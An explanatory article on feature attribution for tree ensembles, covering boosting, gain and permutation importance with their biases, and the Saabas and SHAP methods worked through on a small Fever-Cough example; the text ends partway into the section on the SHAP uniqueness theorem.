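# Explaining Gradient-Boosted Trees and Other Tree Ensembles with Feature Attribution

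## What is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, and why is it hard to read?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by adding or averaging the outputs of many decision trees. The two common forms are the random forest and the gradient-boosted tree ensemble. Both suit tabular data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a loan application) and each column is a feature recorded for every case, such as age or income. Banks and hospitals use these models, often for decisions that someone will later have to justify. Justifying them is hard because a person can read one decision tree from a diagram but cannot take in several hundred at once. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which scores each feature for its part in the model's behaviour, either over a whole dataset or for one prediction, without changing the trees.

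### One tree, then many

A decision tree is a nested set of tests, called splits. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, for instance by checking whether a patient is younger than 55. A row of data goes left or right depending on the result and continues through further splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. To grow a tree, the training algorithm starts with all the training rows in one group, tries the possible splits and keeps the one that most reduces the error. This reduction is called the split's gain. The algorithm then treats each of the two resulting groups in the same way, until it reaches a limit on the tree's size or finds no split worth making. Under squared error, each leaf holds the average outcome of the training rows that reach it.

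Single trees are rarely accurate enough to use alone. A shallow tree is too coarse, and a deep one tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging deep trees that differ from one another. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and each split may be limited to a random subset of the features. The trees then make partly different errors, some of which cancel out when their predictions are averaged.

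Gradient boosting, which goes back to Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), builds its trees in sequence, usually shallow ones, and fits each new tree to whatever the earlier trees got wrong. The update is

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\,h_m(x)$$

where $F_{m-1}$ is the model so far, $h_m$ is the new tree and $\nu$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each tree's contribution. The starting model $F_0$ is a constant. For each training row $i$, with outcome $y_i$ and loss $l$, the new tree's target is the negative gradient

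$$r_i = -\frac{\partial\, l(y_i, F_{m-1}(x_i))}{\partial F_{m-1}(x_i)}$$

which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in the prediction would lower that row's loss. If the loss is half the squared error, $r_i$ is simply $y_i - F_{m-1}(x_i)$, the residual: the actual value minus the predicted one.

An example with four invented patients illustrates two rounds of boosting. The model predicts days in hospital, using a learning rate of 0.5 and trees with a single split each. It starts by predicting the average stay, 10 days, for every patient.

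| Age | Blood pressure | Actual days | Start | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | −3.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 160 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 70 | 120 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 160 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

In the first round the algorithm can split on age or on blood pressure. Age separates the residuals better, with averages of −3 for the two younger patients and +3 for the two older ones. Those averages become the leaf values, the learning rate halves them, and the predictions move to 8.5 and 11.5. Blood pressure separates the new residuals better, with averages of −2 and +2, and half of each average is added to the predictions. The sum of squared residuals falls from 52 to 25 after the first round and to 13 after the second. A third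 tree would split on age again, because the learning rate left half of the age difference uncorrected, so after three rounds the effect of age would be split across two trees.

The widely used boosting library XGBoost refines this method. According to its guide, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, it also uses the second derivative of the loss to calculate leaf values, along with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. At the default penalty, the first tree above would have leaves of −2 and +2 instead of −3 and +3. The finished model is still a list of trees whose outputs go into one total, like a random forest. The two differ only in how the trees are built, so explanation methods for one generally work for the other.

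### Where reading breaks down

The path a row takes through a single decision tree explains the tree's prediction. The tests along the path form a rule, such as one that assigns a particular output to patients who are over 55 and have a blood pressure above 140. A reader can check the rule, disagree with it, or see which test would have to come out differently to change the prediction.

In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained XGBoost on 79 features from each of 14,407 people in a US health survey of the early 1970s to predict their risk of death over the following twenty years. They limited the trees to depth 4, meaning at most four splits between the top and a leaf, and set the learning rate to 0.001. They chose the number of trees, 6,765, by early stopping, which halts training once the error on separate validation data no longer improves.

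A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits and 16 leaves, so the model's 6,765 trees can contain up to 101,475 splits, or about eleven for each person in the training set. To score one person, the model makes up to 27,060 comparisons and adds 6,765 numbers, one from each tree. The calculation is deterministic, and anyone with the model file could print every path. The printout would be a complete and correct account of the prediction, but it would be too long to use. Lundberg and colleagues call the decision path unhelpful for ensembles of many trees.

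The ensemble is hard to read for reasons beyond its length. Blood pressure may appear in thousands of its trees, at different thresholds and beneath different splits, and a later tree may partly undo what an earlier one did. A reader also can't generalise from a sample of trees, because tree 3,000 is fitted to the error left by the first 2,999 and its leaf values mean little without them. A tree of depth 4 can combine four features along one path, so the contribution of a blood-pressure split can depend on three other features of the patient.

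In principle, a tree ensemble can be collapsed into a single tree. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) stress in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that an ensemble is a piecewise-constant function. Its thresholds cut the input space into a grid of boxes, and the output is the same everywhere inside a box. One large tree could list all the boxes, but ten thresholds on each of 79 features already make 11<sup>79</sup> of them, a number with 83 digits. Many neighbouring boxes may share an output, so the smallest equivalent tree could be far smaller than this. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that finding that tree is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The paper also gives an algorithm that works on a range of real datasets, but even the smallest tree that exactly reproduces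 a large ensemble may still be large.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) formally compares how hard it is to interpret a single tree and an ensemble. One problem it studies is whether fixing certain features at their present values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A computer can settle this quickly for a single tree, but for an ensemble that votes on a class the problem is intractable in the worst case, even if every tree is tiny. Reducing the number of trees helps. With a fixed number $k$ of trees, each with at most $m$ leaves, the running time grows roughly as $m^k$. Three trees of 16 leaves give 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but the exponent for a model the size of the mortality model would be 6,765. These are worst-case results for voting ensembles, and a particular forest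 may be easier, but they suggest that using small trees, as boosting does, improves readability less than one might hope.

The usual view, given in scikit-learn's documentation, is that one can understand a single tree by looking at it, but a boosted model only through techniques that summarize it. Friedman called boosted trees interpretable in the abstract of his 2001 paper, but he was offering tools for interpreting them, and his claim depends on the summaries such tools produce.

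### What the trees add up

In the hospital example the total is a number of days and needs no translation. Classification is less direct. Trees can output any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so a boosted classifier for a yes-or-no outcome adds up log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The sigmoid function turns the total into a probability at the end:

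$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

Training works as before. The starting constant is the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. With the usual log loss, the target for each new tree is $y_i - p_i$, the actual label (0 or 1) minus the current predicted probability.

How to read a feature's score depends on whether it is in log-odds or probability. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the log-odds, the scale on which the trees' outputs are summed. If the total was 0 before, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the total was already 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 98%, about an eighth as much. SHAP, a software library that computes feature attributions, explains XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers in log-odds by default. It explains scikit-learn's random forest classifiers in probabilities, because those forests average probabilities directly, so two bar charts that look alike can be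 in different units.

The scale of the trees' total depends on the loss. The mortality model uses a Cox loss, a standard choice in survival analysis, so its trees' outputs sum to the logarithm of a relative death rate. Adding 0.69 to the total doubles the rate. XGBoost takes the exponential of the total and returns the relative rate, so the user again sees a different number from the one the trees summed. A second model in Lundberg and colleagues' paper predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to its last stage within four years. It uses logistic loss, so its trees' outputs sum to log-odds.

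### What there is to explain

Explaining a model can mean at least two things. A global explanation describes the model over a whole dataset, typically with a list of feature importances, one score per feature. For a mortality model, the list might rank age first and blood pressure second. A local explanation describes a single prediction with feature attributions, which are signed scores for how far each feature pushed the output up or down for one patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* distinguishes the two formally by what the scores depend on. A global score depends only on the model, while a local score also depends on the input, so age has one importance in a given ranking but a separate attribution for every patient.

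An explanation of one prediction and a summary of what matters across all predictions cannot replace each other. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Filom and colleagues explain, lenders must tell a rejected applicant the main factors behind the decision. A list of what matters across all applicants would not meet this requirement, because this applicant may have been rejected over a factor that rarely matters for others. Someone deciding which measurements a hospital should keep collecting needs a summary across all patients, and a single patient's scores would be of little help.

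Both kinds of explanation describe the model, but it is easy to misread them as describing what causes the outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. The attributions showed that customers who reported more bugs got higher predicted chances of renewal. This described the model correctly, and the pattern was useful for prediction. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, met and reported more bugs, and renewed anyway. The model had no column for need, so bug reports served as a proxy. Discounts slightly encouraged renewal, but the model associated them with customers leaving, because the simulated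 sales staff gave the largest discounts to people with little need of the product. A company that took the attributions as advice would cut its discounts and lose some renewals as a result.

### Model A and Model B

Nobody can tell by inspecting thousands of trees what the right attribution scores would be, so it is hard to judge a method that produces them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) therefore uses two trees small enough to check by hand. Each tree takes two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough, and outputs a risk score.

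| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Model A is a logical AND, with a score of 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. It splits on Fever first, then on Cough in both branches. Model B is the same function with 10 points added whenever Cough is present, and it splits on Cough first, then on Fever. Both trees have four leaves, one for each combination of symptoms. Two leaves with the same score would normally merge, but small differences kept these apart, and Lundberg and colleagues rounded those differences off. The four combinations are equally common in the data, and for each model, the outcome in every row equals the tree's output.

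The average output is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B. This average is the base value, the starting point for attributions. A patient with both symptoms scores 80 in Model A, which is 60 above the base value, and 90 in Model B, which is 65 above it. A local method has to divide this difference between Fever and Cough.

The two symptoms are interchangeable in Model A, so the training algorithm could just as well have split on Cough first. In Model B, Cough separates high scores from low ones better than Fever does, so the algorithm splits on it first. By any ordinary standard, Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, and more than Fever within Model B.

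## What do built-in importance scores measure, and how can they mislead?

Libraries that train tree ensembles also report feature importances, most of which are by-products of training. The algorithm already calculates how much each split reduces the error, so adding up the reductions for each feature takes little extra computation. Several different scores are called feature importance, and they can rank the same features differently. This can mislead people, who tend to read a bar chart of one score as a ranking of what matters.

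### Gain, split count, cover and permutation importance

The gain of a feature is the total reduction in loss or impurity from all the splits on it. In random forests its usual name is mean decrease in impurity (MDI). For a forest of $T$ trees, each trained on $n$ rows, the MDI of feature $k$ is

$$\mathrm{MDI}(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\ \sum_{t \in S_k(s)} \frac{N(t)}{n}\,\Delta(t)$$

where $S_k(s)$ is the set of nodes in tree $s$ that split on feature $k$, and $N(t)$ is the number of training rows that reach node $t$. The term $\Delta(t)$ is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their numbers of rows. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a node are. In regression it is usually the variance. In classification it is often the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so some libraries call the score Gini importance.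 As Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, the Gini index equals the variance of the class labels when each class has its own 0-or-1 column, so results about one carry over to the other.

Boosting libraries calculate gain from the derivatives of the loss. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, score a split by

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(q_L + q_R - q) - \gamma, \qquad \text{with}\quad q = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

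where $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives over the rows in the node, and $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the values of $q$ for the left and right child. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty on leaf values, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf.

Under half the squared error, a row's first derivative is the negative of its residual, and its second derivative is 1. For the four hospital patients, the residuals before the first tree add up to −6 for the two younger patients and +6 for the two older ones. Without penalties, the split on age therefore scores ½(36/2 + 36/2) = 18, and the split on blood pressure scores 8. With $\lambda$ = 1, the scores drop to 12 and 5.3. If $\gamma$ were then above 12, neither score would exceed the penalty for an extra leaf, and the tree would not split.

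Split count is the number of times the ensemble splits on a feature. Cover is the number of training rows that reach a node, averaged over all the nodes that split on the feature. XGBoost weights each row by the second derivative of its loss, which makes no difference under squared error.

Permutation importance needs only the finished model's predictions. It is the rise in the model's error when someone shuffles one column of the data:

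$$\mathrm{PI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - l\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by the value from a randomly chosen row. Leo Breiman introduced the score for random forests in 2001. He calculated it on each tree's out-of-bag rows, the roughly one third of the data that random sampling leaves out of that tree's training. For other models, analysts generally use a separate test set.

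The default importance measure differs between libraries. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) lists gain as the default for scikit-learn's random forests and gradient boosting. LightGBM has long reported split counts. XGBoost's own Python interface also counts splits by default, but its scikit-learn-style interface reports the average gain over a feature's splits rather than the total. CatBoost estimates how much predictions change when the feature changes. Before comparing two importance charts, it is therefore worth checking that they show the same quantity.

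### The scores for Models A and B

Models A and B, the two small trees for Fever and Cough, show that the choice of score can reverse a ranking. In Model A, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 80, with a variance of 1,200. The first split is on Fever. The outcomes are all 0 for patients without fever and either 0 or 80 for patients with fever, so the variances in the two groups are 0 and 1,600. Each group has half the patients, so the average variance is 800 and Fever's gain is 400. Splitting on Cough removes the remaining 800, which is Cough's gain. In Model B, the variance starts at 1,425. The first split, on Cough, reduces it to 800 for a gain of 625, and Fever's gain is the remaining 800.

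| Score | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average cover | 100% of rows | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

The permutation scores use squared error and assume a dataset so large that shuffling gives every patient a random yes or no.

Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, yet its gain falls from 800 to 625, below that of Fever. Lundberg and colleagues call a score inconsistent if it can fall for a feature when the model changes to rely more on that feature. Gain and split count are both inconsistent. Permutation importance ranks the symptoms correctly in both models. Cover rises for Cough only because Cough has moved to the top of the tree. In Model A, where the symptoms are interchangeable, cover gives Fever twice the score of Cough.

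Gain is misleading here because it depends on the order of the splits. Model A gives 80 points only to patients with both symptoms, and the first split can't isolate them. Most of the gain therefore comes from the second split, and the feature used there gets the credit for it. Making Cough more important moved it to the first split, so Fever got the larger share.

Averaging each symptom's gain over both split orders would solve the problem in this example. If Model B's tree split on Fever first, Fever's gain would be 400 and Cough's 1,025. The averages would then be 600 for Fever and 825 for Cough, compared with 600 each in Model A, so Cough would correctly rank higher in Model B. A random forest that picks one candidate feature at random for each split would roughly average over the orders, since about half its trees would start with each symptom. Boosting doesn't do this unless the user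 turns on random sampling of features, because it takes the best split every time. The two trees show that gain can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens in large ensembles.

### Why noise gets a high score

A feature unrelated to the outcome should have zero importance, but its gain is almost always positive. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) prove in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* that, without penalties, a split can never have negative gain on the training rows. Two leaves, each with its own best value, fit those rows at least as well as one leaf with a shared value. Under squared error, even a randomly placed split on pure noise has an expected gain of $\sigma^2/2n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients in the node.

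Training makes this worse because the algorithm keeps the best possible split. Among 120 patients, a yes-or-no feature offers one split, while a blood measurement with 120 different values offers 119. The largest of 119 chance differences will usually exceed a single one, so the blood measurement is chosen for more splits and accumulates more gain. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) gives the extreme case of an ID column with a separate category for every row. No other feature could reduce the training error more, but the column doesn't help predict outcomes for new rows.

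According to Zhou and Hooker, Breiman and his co-authors noticed the problem in their 1984 book on decision trees. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) made it widely known by testing random forests on data in which no feature predicted the outcome. Each dataset had 120 rows, one continuous feature, four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and an outcome decided by a coin flip. Over 1,000 repetitions, Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories. Split counts were also higher for features with more categories, though the bias was weaker. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every feature, as it should, but it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so a single run could still make that feature look important.

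This noise can hide a real effect. Zhou and Hooker repeated the test with 1,000 rows and a numerical outcome that depended on the yes-or-no feature. The effect had to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations of the random noise before gain reliably ranked that feature first. Boosted trees have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained them on an outcome that depended weakly on a yes-or-no feature and not at all on two others, one with six categories and one continuous. Gain ranked both irrelevant features above the relevant one.

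Li and colleagues worked out how the problem grows with the size of the trees. Consider all trees with depth at most $d$ and at least $m$ training rows in every leaf, grown on $n$ rows and $p$ features. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{T} \sum_{k\ \text{noise}} \mathrm{MDI}(k,T)\right] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where the supremum picks out the tree with the most noise importance and $C$ is a constant. The proof counts the boxes into which such trees can divide the data. There are at most about $(np)^d$ distinct ones, and the logarithm of this number gives $d\log(np)$. The more boxes there are to choose from, the larger the biggest chance difference will be. The $m$ in the denominator comes from averaging, since the squared chance difference between groups of $m$ rows shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

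Leaf size therefore matters most. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 row to 100 cuts the bound by a factor of 100, while doubling the number of features barely changes it. Random forests often grow their trees until each leaf holds a single row. If all the features are noise, the MDI scores of such a tree add up to the entire variance of the outcome. Li and colleagues expect little noise importance once leaves hold more than about $\sqrt{n}$ rows, which would be 100 rows in a dataset of 10,000. Because $C$ is unknown, users can't calculate from the bound how much of a particular score is noise. The proof also assumes that the noise features are independent of the relevant ones, which is rarely true of real data.

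Gain still accurately records training, because the trees did split on the noise, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence about the outcome. Sometimes these splits also make the predictions worse. In a chemistry dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, removing one feature with 224 categories raised LightGBM's test AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, from 0.779 to 0.787.

### Scoring splits on unseen rows

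The noise gets through because MDI judges each split on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose it. Li and colleagues found a way to separate the two steps by rewriting MDI. As a row moves down a tree, the average outcome of the training rows changes from node to node. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the total change at the splits on feature $k$ along the path of row $i$ (these totals are also the Saabas attributions for single predictions). Then the MDI of feature $k$ in one tree is

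$$\mathrm{MDI}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i)\,y_i$$

In Model A, the prediction for a patient with both symptoms starts at the overall average of 20, rises to 40 after the split on Fever and reaches 80 after the split on Cough. Cough's contribution is therefore 40, and the patient's outcome is 80. The other three outcomes are 0, so Cough's MDI is 40 × 80 / 4 = 800, as before.

The corrected score, MDI-oob, takes the same average over the out-of-bag rows. Patterns that a tree learned from noise are unrelated to the outcomes of new rows, so the positive and negative products largely cancel. Recalculating the impurity reductions on the out-of-bag rows would not be enough, because the new node averages would again fit the rows used to judge them.

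To measure the improvement, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with 50 features, five of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. They chose these five from the ten features with the fewest distinct values, the hardest case for MDI. They also took 80 real measurements from each of 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome and simulated outcomes that depended on five of the measurements. The table gives the AUC for finding the relevant features, which is the probability that a random relevant feature ranks above a random noise feature (0.5 for guessing).

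| Score | Simulated data, leaf size 1 | Simulated data, leaf size 100 | Genome data, leaf size 1 | Genome data, leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With single-row leaves, ordinary MDI ranked the noise feature first 88% of the time on the simulated data. Larger leaves helped a great deal, as the bound predicts, and MDI-oob did well at either size. Permutation importance was no better than guessing. Li and colleagues explain that the forests were inaccurate, so shuffling even a relevant feature barely increased their error. In a simulated regression where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, MDI-oob scored only 0.52 with single-row leaves, because removing the bias doesn't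 help when the signal is too weak to detect.

Zhou and Hooker combine training and held-out rows in a different way. They prove that noise features get an expected score of zero with their method, and object that MDI-oob only reduces the bias. In Li and colleagues' tests, the two methods performed about equally well. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a faster correction that takes almost no longer to compute than ordinary MDI.

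These corrections were for random forests. Zhang and colleagues argue that Zhou and Hooker's proof depends on squared error and doesn't carry over to boosting, which uses many other losses. Their method changes the gain formula, which squares each node's gradient sum $G$, in effect using the training rows twice. They compute one factor of $G$ from the training rows, and the other factor and $H$ from held-out rows, with the same number of held-out rows for the node and each of its children. A noise feature then has an expected gain of zero. They tested the score on 14 datasets, each with more than 30 features, by retraining on only the top 10, 20 or 30% of features. On average, the features ranked highest by their score gave more accurate models than those ranked highest by gain, permutation importance or SHAP values.

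One method also uses held-out rows to choose the splits during training. Across 60 datasets, its models had an average accuracy rank of 1.72, against 2.43 for CatBoost, the best of the three standard libraries. The method must divide the training data into three parts, so each part has fewer rows to learn from.

MDI+ goes further and changes the model. In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a regression tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression on its own splits. Each split becomes a column that records whether a row went left, went right or never reached the node. They show that dividing a feature's MDI by the variance of the outcome gives $R^2$, the share of variance in the training outcomes explained by the part of this regression that uses only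 that feature's splits. In Model A, this $R^2$ is 0.33 for Fever and 0.67 for Cough.

MDI+ adds each original feature to the regression, so the model can represent a smooth trend without many stepwise splits. It also penalises large coefficients and predicts each row from a fit that leaves that row out. Agarwal and colleagues report that MDI+ was often more than 10% better than its closest competitor at identifying relevant features. The modified forest also predicted better than the ordinary one on 17 of 18 drug-response tasks. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to single predictions and reports that its advantages also hold for gradient boosting.

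MDI+ is a good choice for a scientist who wants to find genes related to a disease. It is less suitable for a bank that has to audit the forest it already uses, because the scores describe the refitted model. A feature that the bank's forest wrongly relies on might get a low score.

### Shuffling correlated features

Permutation importance avoids the problem with split points because it scores predictions, preferably on rows held out from training. But shuffling a column to break its connection to the outcome also breaks its connections to all the other columns. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows for pregnant men, and the score then depends partly on the model's predictions for them, which the training data did not determine.

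Hooker and Mentch show the effect on a forest trained on two features with a correlation of 0.9, where only the first affects the outcome. The 200 training points lie along a diagonal band, and near the band the forest's predictions correctly do not depend on the second feature. Shuffling that feature scatters the test points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. A leaf that covers one of these corners takes its value from points at one end of the band or the other, so predictions there depend on both features. The irrelevant feature therefore gets a positive importance.

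Correlation can also distort the ranking of features that affect the outcome. In a second simulation with ten features and 2,000 rows, five features had equal effects on the outcome. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for a random forest ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. A linear regression on the same data kept the correct order, so the error also requires a model flexible enough to behave unpredictably where it has no data.

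Shuffling causes only part of the problem. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that forests also tend to choose correlated features for their splits during training. They propose shuffling each feature conditionally, so that its new values remain plausible given the other features. For example, a pregnancy column would be shuffled only among women. With many continuous features, this requires a model of how each feature depends on all the others, and the quality of the scores depends on the quality of that model.

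Another approach is to remove the feature, or shuffle it before training, and then train a new model. Neither model has to make predictions for impossible rows, but this requires training one extra model per feature. For the mortality model, with 79 features and 6,765 trees, that would be about half a million more trees. Hooker and Mentch prefer shuffling to removal because both models then have the same number of columns, which makes their errors easier to compare.

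They tried this on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest with 14 features. Ordinary permutation importance ranked temperature high, but after retraining it was among the less important features. The dataset also includes the "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained forest may have used instead of the measured temperature. Someone using the ordinary scores to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more after retraining.

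Retraining and conditional shuffling both lower the scores of correlated features, because one feature can stand in for another. If two columns hold nearly the same information, removing either barely reduces performance, and both can score close to zero even when the model needs one of them. Hooker and Mentch know of no reliable check except to remove or shuffle the pair together and retrain, and 79 features make 3,081 pairs. Retraining also measures how much worse a new model performs without the feature, while the existing model may rely heavily on a feature that a new one could do without.

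Whether the extra importance of correlated features is an error depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) found that ordinary permutation importance was unbiased when no feature was related to the outcome. It gave correlated features a larger share only when some of them had a real effect. This can be useful in genetics, where markers close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. A cluster of high scores may help researchers locate the variant responsible, even if most markers in the cluster have no effect themselves.

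## How can a single prediction be divided among its features?

A patient with both symptoms scores 80 in Model A, 60 points above the base value, and an explanation of her score has to divide those 60 points between her fever and her cough. The simplest method follows her path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature used in that split. SHAP values instead average each symptom's contribution over every order in which her symptoms could become known.

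### Following the path

Saabas's blog post *Why model interpretation?* (2014) describes the simpler method. Whenever a split on a row's path changes the average outcome, the Saabas method credits the change to the feature in that split. The changes add up to the difference between the average at the top of the tree and the value in the leaf, so

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{k} \mathrm{contrib}(x,k)$$

where $c$ is the average at the top and $\mathrm{contrib}(x,k)$ is the total change at the splits on feature $k$. A random forest averages its trees, so the contributions are averages too. In a boosted model they are sums. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) had already proposed contributions for single predictions, though Saabas reached his version independently.

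Model A splits on Fever first, and the average along the patient's path goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so Fever gets 20 points and Cough gets 40. Model B splits on Cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. Cough matters more in Model B, yet its attribution drops from 40 to 25, below Fever's 40.

As with gain, the credit the Saabas method gives a feature depends on where in the tree it appears, and the distortion grows with depth. Suppose a tree gives 80 points to patients with fever, cough and headache and 0 to everyone else, and all eight combinations are equally common. For a patient with all three symptoms, the average prediction starts at the base value of 10 and doubles at each split, to 20, 40 and 80. The symptoms are interchangeable, but the method gives 10 points to the first one in the tree, 20 to the second and 40 to the third. Lundberg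 and colleagues find this particularly troubling because training tends to put the most useful features near the top, where they get the least credit.

### Averaging over the orders

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value to cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. If the players join one at a time and each receives the amount they add to the group's payoff, a player's share depends on who has already joined. The Shapley value therefore averages that share over every possible order of joining.

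To apply this to a prediction, let the players be the $M$ features. The payoff $f_x(S)$ is the model's output for row $x$ when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and the rule that supplies it is the value function. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\Big[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of the $M!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$: they can come in any of $|S|!$ orders, and the features after $i$ in any of $(M-|S|-1)!$.

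For Models A and B, the natural payoff is the average score of all patients who share the known symptoms. For instance, if only the fever is known, Model B's payoff is 45, the average of 0 and 90.

| Known about the patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

With two features there are only two orders to average.

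| | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value (average) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas method | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The SHAP values are equal in Model A, where the symptoms are interchangeable, and Cough's value is 5 points higher in Model B. The Saabas method does the same calculation for only one order, the order in which the features appear on the path. Fever comes first in Model A and Cough comes first in Model B, so comparing the models' Saabas values mixes two different calculations.

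The extra 5 points come from the term that Model B adds to Model A, which is worth 10 points if the patient has a cough. Half the patients do, so the term averages 5, and a patient with a cough is 5 above that average. The SHAP values for a sum of functions are the sums of the individual functions' SHAP values, which is why an ensemble can be explained one tree at a time. Saabas contributions also add up over trees, but they depend on which trees are used to build the function. If Model B consisted of Model A's tree and a second tree with one split on Cough, the Saabas method would give Fever 20 and Cough 45, instead of 40 and 25.

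An attribution applies to a single row, so a negative value does not mean that the feature lowers predictions in general. A patient with a fever but no cough scores 0 in Model A, 20 below the base value. Her SHAP values are +10 for the fever and −30 for the absence of a cough. The fever does not change her final score, but it gets a positive attribution because fever patients score above average when it is not known whether they have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever's attribution is +30. A reader of Saabas's post found this effect in a model of house prices. Two houses differed only in living area, but the number of rooms contributed −96 to one prediction and −44 to the other. Saabas replied that a different value at the top of a tree can send a row into a branch where other features matter.

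The Saabas method gets closer to SHAP values as the trees in an ensemble split on features in more orders. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the two coincide for yes-or-no features in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with randomly chosen splits, because every order then appears equally often. The proof does not cover boosted ensembles, which are finite and choose their splits greedily, although the approximation improved with the number of trees in the kidney disease experiments. SHAP still includes the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to splits low in the tree. Applying the exact SHAP formula directly takes a great deal of computation, since the mortality model's 79 features have about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> subsets. Practical use therefore depends on TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of trees to avoid listing the subsets.

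### What the uniqueness theorem proves

The main argument for SHAP values is a theorem from game theory. Lundberg and colleagues state it with three properties.

- *Local accuracy*: the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$.
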